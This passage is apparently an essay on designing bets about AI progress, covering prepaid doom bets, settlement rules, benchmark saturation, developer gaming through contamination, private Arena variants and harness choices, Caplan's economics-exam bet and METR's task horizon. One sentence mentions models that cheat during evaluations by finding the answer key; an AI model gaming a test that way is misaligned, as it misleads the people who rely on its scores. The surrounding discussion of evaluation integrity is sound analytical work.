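iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* points out that a prepaid bet is a loan. Someone who receives $100 now and owes $200 in ten years is borrowing at 7.18% a year. Yudkowsky received $100 and might have to pay back $200 after thirteen years, which is a rate of about 5.5% above inflation. Caplan described the bet as mainly a prediction that real interest rates would stay below that level. Yudkowsky's acceptance of these terms therefore doesn't necessarily mean that he put the chance of doom at 50% or more.

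If Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 at 2% above inflation, he would owe about $129 in 2030 instead of $200. Neither a bank nor Caplan could collect if the world ended, so the cheaper loan is better for Yudkowsky whatever he thinks the chance of doom is. If he couldn't borrow below 5.5%, the bet was a good deal for him even if he thought doom was unlikely. The same problem applies to Caplan, because an investment that grows to $129 is also worthless to him if the world ends. We can therefore infer very little about either man's probability of doom from the fact that he accepted these terms.

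*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports a repeat of the bet with Greg Colbourn, who took the pessimistic side. Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date. Because the bet lasts less than four years, the implied interest rate is at least 19% a year. Colbourn's willingness to pay so much is stronger evidence than Yudkowsky's, unless he had no cheaper way to borrow or valued the publicity. Caplan also says he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. That is a fair challenge to someone who is almost certain of doom by 2030, but less so to someone who puts the risk at 20%, since they would still have an 80% chance of having to repay the debt.

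Prepayment matters less for a bet on a benchmark, because a model can reach a high score long before money loses its value. When a reader suggested prepayment to the person taking Barnett and Besiroglu's 2030 terms, he replied that he was betting on frightening progress by the deadline, not on a catastrophe. Prepayment also makes default more likely, since the person paid in advance will probably have spent the money years before repayment is due.

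### Settling before the final answer

Bettors can also divide a long bet into shorter ones. *Tamay's Shortform* (Besiroglu, 2022) describes a procedure with five-year periods, which Besiroglu and Barnett shortened to two years in their offer. Two people agree on odds for a distant question and set a review date. On that date, each sends their current probability to an intermediary, who announces both at once. Either person may then end the bet, and the payment depends on how far the average of the new probabilities has moved from the original odds.

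Suppose Ana agrees to buy a contract from Ben that pays $100 if the answer is "yes". They set the price at $55, halfway between their forecasts. Two years later, Ana says 80% and Ben says 50%. The average is now 65%, so Ben pays Ana the $10 difference and the bet ends.

Ben could gain by pretending his probability was 20%, which would lower the average to 50% and leave Ana owing him $5. To prevent this, Besiroglu requires each person to accept further bets, on either side, at the probability they reported. Ana could then pay Ben $20 for a contract he privately thinks is worth $50. The lie improves his result on the first contract by $15 but costs him an expected $30 on each new one, so he expects to lose money overall if the follow-up bet is more than half the size of the original.

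Besiroglu's readers found two other problems. If Ana and Ben had originally traded at $50, the average of their unchanged forecasts would still be 55% at the review, and Ana would receive $5 although nobody had learned anything. They could fix this by recording both probabilities at the start and paying only for changes in the average. The second problem, which is harder, is that neither person's forecast may get closer to the truth on a question that nobody can yet test. Two stubborn people could report the same figures at every review without showing an observer which of them was right. The reader who raised this problem recommended betting on nearer events instead.

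In a prediction market, a trader can also get out before the bet resolves, for example by buying "yes" at 40 cents and selling at 65 cents when opinion changes. But someone has to be willing to buy, and markets that resolve far in the future attract fewer traders. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives the example of a contract that costs 50 cents and is really worth 60. A buyer expects to gain ten cents whether it resolves tomorrow or in five years, but over five years the same money could earn more in bonds, with much less risk.

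The lack of traders can also distort the price. If a contract that pays $1 costs 90 cents and the event is 97% likely, a buyer who holds it for eight years can expect to earn less than 1% a year. Few people will buy for that return, so the price stays too low. Page and Clemen studied more than 500,000 transactions across 1,787 markets and found that the prices of distant events tended to be too close to 50%.

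Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, now pay interest on open positions to reduce this problem. Too few long-term markets have resolved since the change to show whether it works, so Maresca simulated the trading with language models. When the time to resolution rose from four days to two years, the share of their wealth that simulated traders put into the market fell from 75% to 17%. Paying interest raised it to 62%. The longer wait biased prices by only 0.72 percentage points, compared with the 4.7 to 10.9 points that Maresca says Page and Clemen found. The simulation supports paying interest, but language models may be more patient and consistent than human traders, so I would not assume that the bias in real markets is as small.

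Two people can also bet on how a public forecast will move. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, Helm-Burger offered $1,000 against $100 that artificial general intelligence would arrive within five years, with the bet to be resolved by a Metaculus question. He and Burja could instead have bet on what arrival date Metaculus forecasters would predict a year later. That bet would resolve much sooner, but it would measure the forecasters' opinions, which might all be wrong in the same direction.

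Finally, the loser can concede before the deadline, as Barnett and Besiroglu both did in 2023. Some bettors write this into the terms. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a twenty-year bet in which the loser must pay as soon as the result is unambiguous. Such clauses usually help only the side that expects rapid change. A single quarter of explosive growth could settle MacAskill and Moll's bet in 2030, but Moll would have to wait for the figures for the end of 2033 to prove that there hadn't been one.

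### Why a bet can resolve too soon

Ana and Ben could avoid a long wait by betting on next month's score, but they may predict almost the same score for next month even if they predict very different scores for three years from now.

Suppose they agree on today's value of a measure such as the task horizon. Ana expects it to double every four months and Ben expects it to double every seven. After *t* months, Ana predicts that it will have grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/4), and Ben by a factor of 2^(*t*/7). Ana's prediction divided by Ben's is therefore 2^(*t*/4 − *t*/7), or 2^(3*t*/28):

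| Months from now | Ana's prediction (today = 1) | Ben's prediction (today = 1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 8.0 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 19 | 26.9 | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| 24 | 64.0 | 10.8 | 5.9 |

Now suppose each measurement may be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. (METR's actual error bars vary by model.) At twelve months, any reading from 4 to 16 would fit Ana's view, and any from 1.6 to 6.6 would fit Ben's. A reading of 10 would count against Ben, but a reading of 5 would fit both views, and someone would still win the bet, possibly because of measurement error.

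The two ranges stop overlapping when the ratio reaches four, because Ana's prediction divided by two then equals Ben's multiplied by two. That happens after 18.7 months, so a bet can't reliably separate the two views before about 19 months. An earlier result may still favour one of them if it falls outside the overlap.

The wait grows quickly as the expected doubling times get closer. If Ben expected the measure to double every five months instead of every seven, and Ana still expected four, they would need to wait 40 months. They would also need to wait longer if today's value could be off by the same factor as the later measurement. In the worst case, the two errors would combine to a factor of four either way, and the predictions would have to differ by a factor of sixteen. With the original doubling times of four and seven months, that would take 37 months.

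The timing of new models also adds luck to a bet. If a leading model comes out every four months and doubles the best published score each time, a bettor could be right about the trend and still lose because the deadline fell the day before a release, when the best score was half what it would be the next day.

### When the benchmark runs out

Ana and Ben can't solve this by choosing a very late date, because the benchmark may be saturated by then, meaning the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them.

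Scores on ARC-AGI-2 went from near zero to leaving little room for improvement in nine months. The benchmark is a set of abstract puzzles in which a system sees a few examples of a pattern on a grid and has to work out the rule. The best score verified by its owner, the ARC Prize Foundation, rose from 3% in May 2025 to 84.6% in February 2026 and 92.5% in July 2026.

The error rate halved between February and July, from 15.4% to 7.5%, so the systems may still have been improving quickly. But the score rose by less than eight points, and differences that small are hard to interpret. On a test of 100 equally informative tasks, a system that is 90% reliable will often score 87% or 93% by chance.

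Suppose that in May 2025 Ana expected a system to score 80% within nine months, and Ben expected it to take twenty months. Ana would have won a bet on whether a system would reach 80% by February 2026. A bet with a deadline of May 2027 would have favoured neither of them, because both would have predicted "yes".

The same limit applies to a measure that grows by doubling if its tasks aren't hard enough to register very high values. Suppose the benchmark in the earlier example can't measure anything above eight times today's value. Ana expects it to reach that ceiling in twelve months, when Ben expects it to be at 3.3 times today's value. Their predictions differ most at that point, by a factor of 2.4, because Ana's then stays at the ceiling while Ben's keeps rising until it gets there at 21 months. They need a ratio of four, so no date will work with this benchmark. They would need one that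 can measure about 25 times today's value, which is what Ana predicts for the month when the ratio reaches four.

### Choosing the date

To find the earliest useful date, Ana and Ben can each write down a prediction for every month and mark the first month in which the two predictions differ by more than measurement error could explain. The latest useful date is when the one who expects faster progress thinks the benchmark will reach its ceiling, or when somebody has to make the decision that the bet is meant to inform, whichever comes first. They should choose the earliest useful date, because every extra month ties up money and leaves more time for the bet to be voided or for one of them to default. Adding a few months is sensible if new models come out irregularly.

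If the earliest useful date falls after the latest one, they need a different benchmark. A more precise benchmark would make the earliest date sooner, and a harder one would make the latest date later. In the doubling example, halving the error on the logarithmic scale, from a factor of 2 to a factor of about 1.4, would reduce the wait from 19 months to a little over nine months. Ana would then expect the measure to reach about five times today's value, which is below the ceiling that made the original bet impossible.

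When no better benchmark exists, interim bets can partly solve this problem. Ana and Ben could choose several dates and set a threshold for each one halfway between their predictions, counted in doublings. Ana would win the six-month bet if the measure had grown by a factor of more than 2.3, the twelve-month bet if it had grown by more than 5.1, and the nineteen-month bet if it had grown by more than 13.3. They might stake $10, $30 and $100 respectively, since the later results are more informative. A foundation that had to make a decision after a year would have two results to use, although neither would be conclusive.

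Three wins for Ana would be weaker evidence than three wins on independent bets. If the benchmark consistently overstates what models can do, and does so more as the tasks get longer, it will favour her every time.

Markers can also be different events that come before the one in dispute, such as a company reporting that AI agents complete most of its short research tasks. Rethink Priorities notes in a discussion of long-range forecasting that this replaces the original problem with that of working out which milestones predict the final outcome, and how well. The experts in the *Conditional Trees* study expected to learn much less from early questions than from late ones. A bet that resolves quickly does nothing to settle the larger question if neither result would change either bettor's view of it.

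## How developers can raise a score without the capability

Ana and Ben may choose a relevant benchmark and a sensible date and still learn little from their bet, because the company that built the model wants a high score to attract customers and investors. The company also knows far more than either bettor about how it trained and tested the model.

Gaming a benchmark means raising the score by more than the ability it measures has improved. A company that trains a model on thousands of competition problems isn't gaming a test of such problems if the model gets better at solving them. If the training helps with nothing else, the benchmark may have a validity problem, but the score still reflects the model's skill at competition problems. Gaming is also different from test error, which can raise or lower a score without anyone trying to exploit it.

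Testing a model on new questions can often show whether a higher score reflects greater ability. Suppose training raises a model's score from 60% to 80%, and the benchmark's creators then write more questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the model also scores about 80% on those, the improvement was real. If it scores 65%, about 15 of the 20 points came from something other than improved ability.

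The distinction is harder to apply when nobody has cheated. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, points out that a company might buy a training environment (a set of practice tasks with automatic scoring) that happens to closely resemble a hidden benchmark. The model would then do well on new questions in the same style, so the score would be legitimate, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a sign of general ability. Critics make the same complaint about METR's task horizon.

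### Why a pass loses value and a failure keeps it

Suppose a model has a 0.8 chance of reaching a threshold if some claim about its ability is true, and a 0.2 chance if the claim is false. Reaching the threshold is then evidence for the claim by 4 to 1, and missing it is evidence against the claim by the same ratio.

Now suppose gaming turns half of all failures into passes. The chance of a pass rises from 0.8 to 0.9 if the claim is true and from 0.2 to 0.6 if it is false, so a pass favours the claim by only 1.5 to 1. The chance of a failure halves in both cases, from 0.2 to 0.1 if the claim is true and from 0.8 to 0.4 if it is false, so a failure still counts against the claim by 4 to 1.

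| Share of failures that gaming turns into passes | Chance of a pass if the claim is true | Chance of a pass if it is false | A pass favours the claim by | A failure counts against it by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 10% | 82% | 28% | 2.9 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 25% | 85% | 40% | 2.1 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 50% | 90% | 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 75% | 95% | 80% | 1.2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

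If the claim is true, the bet yields an average of 1.2 bits of evidence for it without gaming, but only 0.33 bits when gaming turns half of the failures into passes. Even a little gaming greatly weakens the evidence, because most failures happen when the claim is false.

A failed benchmark remains equally strong evidence against a claim about a model's capability only if gaming turns the same share of failures into passes whether the claim is true or false. The share may be higher when the claim is false, because a company with a weak model may have more reason to game the benchmark. If a model would pass without gaming 80% of the time when the claim was true and 20% of the time when it was false, a pass would favour the claim by 4 to 1 and a failure would count against it by 4 to 1. If gaming then turned half of the failures into passes when the claim was false and none when it was true,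 those ratios would fall to about 1.3 to 1 for a pass and 2 to 1 for a failure.

Gaming also changes the odds that bettors should accept. Ana thought "yes" was 70% likely and Ben thought it was 40% likely. If both decide that gaming would turn half of the "no" outcomes into "yes", their probabilities rise to 85% and 70%. Ben now expects a "yes" too, so he should refuse to bet against it at even stakes, although he is as sceptical about the technology as before. They can still bet if Ana buys a contract from Ben that pays $1 on a "yes", at a price between 70 and 85 cents. A "yes" would then provide 0.28 bits of evidence for Ana's view over Ben's, down from 0.81, while a "no" would still provide one bit for Ben's.

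### Contamination, access and defective tests

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test's questions or answers. It can happen accidentally, since companies train models on huge amounts of web text and people post test questions online.

Comparing a model's results on questions from before and after its training data ends can show whether it has memorised answers. In 2023 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests. It regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September 2021 but none published after 12 September. Problems in the same category are unlikely to have become much harder within a week, so the model had probably memorised the earlier ones. It could also give a link to the contest a problem came from, without internet access.

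A developer may also have access to a test that the public can't see. OpenAI funded the creation of Epoch AI's FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Most people learned this only after OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark for its o3 model in December 2024. Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI, acknowledged that Epoch should have been more open about the arrangement. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and no evidence has emerged that it did.

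Access can help a company even if it keeps such a promise. The company can see which kinds of problems its model gets wrong and buy similar training data, or test several versions of a model and release the one that scores best. Someone betting on a FrontierMath score would have wanted to know about the funding before agreeing to a threshold.

As a safeguard, Epoch AI withheld some problems from OpenAI. How much this helps depends on the number of problems withheld. Suppose a model solves about half of the 250 problems its developer has seen, and the evaluator also tests it on 50 that the developer has not. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 15 percentage points between the two scores. A smaller advantage from access would probably go unnoticed, even though an advantage of 10 points could decide a bet.

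High scores are suspicious when a benchmark has both defective tests and contamination. In the SWE-bench family of benchmarks, a model has to fix a real problem in an open-source program, and software tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro in 2026 and found defective tests.

Suppose a task asks for a function to report an error, and the test accepts only one exact wording that the task never mentions. A programmer who solved the problem correctly would probably fail, while a model that had memorised the original fix would pass. If 10 of 100 tasks have this defect, a solver that hasn't seen the fixes can score about 90%. A model that scores 96% must have passed at least six of the defective tasks, which is almost impossible without having seen the fixes.

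Without contamination, tests that reject correct work have the opposite effect to gaming. In the earlier example, if such tests turned half of all passes into failures, a pass would still favour the claim by 4 to 1, but a failure would count against it by only 1.5 to 1. Someone who bets "no" on a faulty coding benchmark therefore has an advantage that has nothing to do with AI, at least until the benchmark's owner fixes the tests.

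### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

A company can also raise its score by taking a test many times and publishing only the best result. The best-documented dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players from the results of their matches. On the scale it uses, a model with score *A* should beat a model with score *B* with probability

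1/(1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of votes (leaving ties aside), and a lead of 11 points means winning 51.6%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these contests and found that some companies had tested several unreleased variants of a model at once. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on a leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard between January and March. The companies did not have to publish the scores of variants they decided not to release.

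Even if all the variants are equally good, the highest of several scores tends to be too high, because each score depends partly on which visitors happened to vote. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, a gap wide enough to fit four other developers' models on the leaderboard. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

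LMArena objected, in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap. They do, and by a rough calculation chance would produce a gap of at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only its best score is exploiting that chance variation. The more serious disagreement is about the size of the effect.

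If scores vary around an average with standard deviation *σ*, the highest of 10 will on average be about 1.5*σ* above it, the highest of 20 about 1.9*σ* and the highest of 50 about 2.2*σ*. One can therefore work backwards from each side's estimate of the gain to the spread it implies:

| Estimate | Variants | Gain in points | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary of simulation | 10 | 100 | 65 |
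| Singh and colleagues, description of simulation | 20 | 50 | 27 |
| LMArena | 50 | 11 | 5 |

The two figures from Singh and colleagues can't both describe the same set of variants, and luck in the voting would produce a spread far smaller than 65 points. LMArena's estimate that luck adds 11 points is plausible. It assumes 3,000 votes, and with that many votes between evenly matched models, the standard deviation from luck alone should be about 6 points.

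The larger estimates are more plausible if the variants really differ in quality. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply to the paper's simulation, argues that critics should distinguish choosing a better variant from choosing a lucky score, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. LMArena takes the same view and, according to The Decoder, said it is a good thing if testing helps companies build models that millions of people prefer.

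This is a good defence as long as the public gets the variant that earned the score and the bettors care about the preferences of Arena visitors. Meta's Llama 4 did not meet the first condition. In April 2025 its Maverick model rose to second place, and users were puzzled to find it worse than models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the likely explanation is that Meta had entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality". Someone who had bet on the ranking as a measure of the downloadable model would have been paid based on a different version's score.

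Companies can also train on what Arena visitors ask. A company that runs its own model on its own servers sees every request the Arena sends to it, and testing more variants gives it more requests. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, an automatically graded set of Arena-style questions. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data in the training mix and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of it. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about votes from real people. The experiment shows that a model can improve at Arena-style questions without improving much on other tasks, but it doesn't show how much any company gained on the Arena.

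Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. The two sides also disagreed about whether companies had equal access to private testing. Singh and colleagues called private testing an unstated policy for a few preferred companies, whereas LMArena said it had published its rules in March 2024 and that anyone could submit as many variants as its system could handle.

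Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every variant's score permanently and suggested a limit of about three variants at a time. Readers could then correct for luck, because they would know whether a score was the best of two or the best of 27. LMArena said its policy already prevented companies from reporting just their highest score, because it published only the score of the model they released. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed with this answer, because a company could still test dozens of models and release only the one with the highest score.

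LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected another 2,000 votes. By September 2025 LMArena also had a rule limiting the leaderboard to generally available models.

Bettors should consider when a bet settles, because fresh votes dilute the effect of luck on a score. If luck has added 11 points to a score based on 3,000 votes, another 3,000 votes will cut the excess to about 5.5 points, and another 30,000 instead will cut it to one. A bet that settles on launch day uses the score when it is most inflated. Waiting for the provisional mark to be removed would help only partly, because 2,000 fresh votes would still leave an excess of about 6.6 points. Ana and Ben should wait for many more votes than that, or require a lead larger than the margin of error.

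### Two scores for one model on the same day

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the earlier part of a long conversation so that the model can keep using it. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

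The harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. On the games it solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

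OpenAI had been arguing for such a change since July. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard got past the first level. Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was retained and compaction was switched on.

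| Model | Official or Standard harness | With retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | no comparable figure |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Whether a higher score counts as gaming depends on how the developer got the extra points. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, ruled out any harness built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepted general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the test. He admitted that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons unfair, but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

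By that standard the 99.9% is legitimate. A customer who uses the same settings gets a model that retains its earlier reasoning, and discarding that reasoning after every move makes the model look less capable than it is in practice. But the score was then used in a misleading comparison. According to TNW, which admits it did so too, many outlets set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. OpenAI gave only the higher figure in the opening of its launch announcement and described the benchmark as saturated.

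TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. With similar settings, Sol reached only 38.3%, so about 60 of Astra's points can't have come from the settings alone. This comparison is rough because OpenAI ran Sol's test itself. On the Standard harness, the two models are 55 points apart. Astra was much better in both like-for-like comparisons.

A bet with a threshold is more sensitive to the choice of harness. If Ana had bet that ARC Prize would publish a score of at least 80% by the end of 2026, she would have won with one harness and lost with the other. Naming ARC Prize as the evaluator would not have settled who won, because ARC Prize published both scores.

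### Bettors who already know the score

Private testing also lets some people know a result before the public does. Markets on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a month have often used the Arena's ranking to decide the winner. An employee who has seen an unreleased model's score could buy "yes" at 40 cents when the chance is really 95%, and expect to gain 55 cents per contract at the sellers' expense.

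Trades by insiders make the price more accurate, which helps people who only read it. But outsiders who keep losing to insiders will eventually stop trading, and then the price will reflect little beyond what a few employees know. In a private bet, if Ana works for the company and has already seen the score, her win reflects that access, so Ben has no reason to change his mind about the speed of AI progress.

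Companies can influence the result as well as foresee it, because they choose when to release a model. Singh and colleagues describe a week in November 2024 when a Google model took first place on the Arena on the 14th, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and a new Google model retook the lead on the 21st. They infer that Google was testing several variants at once, since it was unlikely to have developed a new model in a week. A market on which company led the Arena would have paid OpenAI's backers if it closed on the evening of the 20th, but Google's if it closed a day later.

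Two people making a private bet can agree to disclose any access to unreleased results and to settle the bet early if either gains such access. This relies on honesty, as private bets generally do. A public market can ban employees of the companies involved, but it may struggle to catch an employee who passes the information to a friend.

### What held-out tests and independent runs cost

A held-out test, whose questions developers have not been able to see, is the most direct defence against contamination, but it becomes less secure with each use. To test a commercial model, an evaluator normally sends the questions to the company's servers, where the company could record them. Because of this risk, ARC Prize calls the ARC-AGI-3 questions it uses on commercial models the Semi-Private set.

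The evaluator can replace the questions regularly, run the model on computers the company doesn't control, or ask the company to promise not to keep the questions. Replacing questions is expensive when each one takes a specialist days to write. It also makes scores harder to compare over time, since nobody can be certain that the new set is exactly as hard as the old one. Barnett wished he had read fifty MATH questions before choosing a threshold, but bettors can't do that with private questions unless the owner publishes some representative examples.

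When the benchmark's owner or another third party runs the test, a company can't choose its best attempt or its own grader. But testing one model on ARC-AGI-3 costs $19,000 to $26,000, so an organisation can't repeat the test many times to reduce the influence of luck. Two people with a $100 bet can't commission a test at all, so they depend on whatever the evaluator decides to publish.

Fixing the harness and the budget makes scores comparable, but Sol's 7.8% shows that a fixed harness can understate what a model can do. A harness that suits one company's models may put another's at a disadvantage, and it can become outdated as models gain new features. A fixed budget can also understate ability. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that entries in its public competition run under strict computing limits, which makes them comparable with one another but not with a commercial model whose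 run cost thousands of dollars. A bettor who cares whether AI can do something at all should use the best result from any general-purpose harness, while one who cares about the rate of improvement should keep the same harness throughout.

In some runs, the model itself cheats, for instance by finding the answer key during the test, and the evaluator needs a rule for scoring those runs.

### Caplan's economics exams

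Another defence is to write the test after the company has finished training the model. Teachers write new exams every term, and Caplan and Barnett based a bet on such exams.

In January 2023, Caplan gave ChatGPT the midterm exam from his labour economics course at George Mason University. It scored 31 out of 100, a D, and he concluded that enthusiasts were exaggerating. Barnett thought a D was remarkable progress for a computer program and challenged him to bet on what would come next.

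In *AI Bet!*, Caplan bets Barnett $500 that an AI will not get an A or A- on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms. Caplan must give the exams to an AI of Barnett's choice by 30 January 2029. The AI may take each exam only once, and Caplan will grade it on the same scale as his students. Barnett paid his $500 at the start, and the terms allow for expected inflation. If Barnett thinks an exam or a grade is unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok, who may replace the exam with Caplan's next most recent one. If Tabarrok excludes more than four exams, the bet is off and Barnett gets his money back.

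These terms guard against several kinds of false pass. The AI gets one attempt at each exam, so nobody can publish the best of 27. The company doesn't know its model will be tested on these exams, so it has little reason to train for them. Caplan's students take the same exams, which gives a natural standard for an A. The terms don't exclude exams he has already posted online, which would be less secure, but he should have six newer ones by 2029.

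GPT-4 came out two months after the bet. Barnett tried it on the same labour economics midterm and gave it 66 out of 100, as he reports in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. An A started at 60. Caplan graded a separate set of GPT-4's answers, which a reader had sent him, and gave them 73. Only three of his students had done better.

In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that his first thought was contamination. He had published the exam and suggested answers on his blog in January, so the new model might have trained on them. Friends who knew the subject assured him that the model's training data predated the post.

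In April 2023 Caplan ran a better test by giving GPT-4 the midterm from a new course, for which no earlier exams existed. It scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class, as he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. If GPT-4 had earned its first A by memorising answers, it should have done much worse on the new exam. Contamination could still have helped in a weaker sense, because some questions asked what a published author had argued, and the author's work could have been in GPT-4's training data. On the first exam it got full marks for both questions of that kind. But Caplan's students were supposed to have read the same authors, so most people would count this as knowledge of the course.

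The bet's weak point is that Caplan, the grader, stands to lose $500. He knew which answers came from an AI and could in principle mark them harshly or set harder exams. Some of his readers complained that he took off points for disagreeing with his politics. But there is no sign that he graded dishonestly, since he gave GPT-4 an A twice when a lower grade would have helped him, and his mark on the first exam was higher than Barnett's. The grading still involved a lot of judgment. For the two longer answers, Caplan gave 32 of the 40 points and Barnett gave 17, although part of the gap arose because GPT-4 wrote different answers each time. The appeal judge, Tabarrok, was not neutral either, because he had told Caplan before the bet that AI could already beat most of their students.

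Caplan did not concede after the first A. He gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck, which is about right for someone who expects an AI to get an A on nine exams out of ten, since it would then get at least five A's out of six 89% of the time. He told The Guardian it was reasonable to forecast that he would lose. A February 2025 copy of a Manifold page, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, shows traders giving him a 7% chance. Caplan changed his mind about AI within three months of making the bet, but two A's don't meet its terms, so the formal test is still the one due by January 2029.

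Someone has to write and mark each fresh exam, and the difficulty varies from year to year, as it did at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But the Olympiad is a good example of how to reduce the grader's influence. Burnham notes that two judges score every solution using detailed instructions, and that they received Google's solutions anonymously. Ana and Ben could do something similar by mixing an AI's exam papers with students' papers and hiring a grader who doesn't know about the bet.

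### Combining many benchmarks

The main advantage of a composite measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index is that a company that can raise one score improperly may not be able to raise twenty. In a simple average of ten tests, an undeserved 20 points on one test raises the average by only two points. Luck also matters less, since independent errors partly cancel out.

A composite index protects only against gaming that is specific to one test. A harness that retains reasoning might raise scores on every long task in the index, and if companies train heavily on everything a computer can grade, scores on all the automatically graded benchmarks will rise together. An index made mostly of mathematics and programming tests could also rise quickly while AI made little progress on other kinds of work.

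Developers can still raise a model's composite score by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a model would score 90% on five benchmarks and 50% on another five. Its average across all ten would be 70%, but if its developer publishes only the first five results and nobody else runs the other tests, a simple average of the available scores is 90%. The Epoch Capabilities Index adjusts statistically for the difficulty of each benchmark, which corrects for easy tests but not for a model's unusual weakness on the missing ones.

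A bet on an index also needs a stricter version clause than a bet on a single test. When Epoch AI adds a benchmark or corrects an old score, it re-estimates the whole index, which can change the scores of models released years earlier. Ana and Ben could instead bet on the difference between two models' scores in the same edition, for example that the best model of December 2027 will score at least 15 points above GPT-6 Astra. A revision that moves every model by the same amount would not change the result.

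## How METR's task horizon is measured, and how precisely

METR's task horizon expresses a model's ability in hours of human work, while the points of a composite index have no natural meaning. This helps explain why the task horizon became the best-known measure of AI progress. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen mention that the *New York Times* called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire". According to Transformer, the group behind *AI 2027* considered METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

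A four-hour horizon means that a model has an even chance of replacing four hours of human labour. People often mistake the horizon for the length of time a model can work on its own, but METR explained in its January 2026 note on the limits of the method that models usually finish tasks much faster than people do.

### From timed tasks to one number

Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take people anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. David Rein, a METR researcher, describes several in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. One of the easiest is to identify which of a few files is likely to contain a password. Another, which takes a few minutes, is to write a short script that processes a small data file. One of the hardest is to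 repair a neural network that has been partly scrambled, which takes a machine-learning engineer about eight hours.

METR times skilled professionals as they attempt the tasks, usually with about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR uses the geometric mean so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the result.

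Failed attempts don't count toward a task's length, because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. If nobody attempted a task, or nobody succeeded, a METR researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help. Fithian and Nguyen found that 29% of the task times in the suite are estimates.

Each model then attempts each task, typically eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the probability *p* that the model will succeed at a task that takes a human a time *t*:

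*p*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

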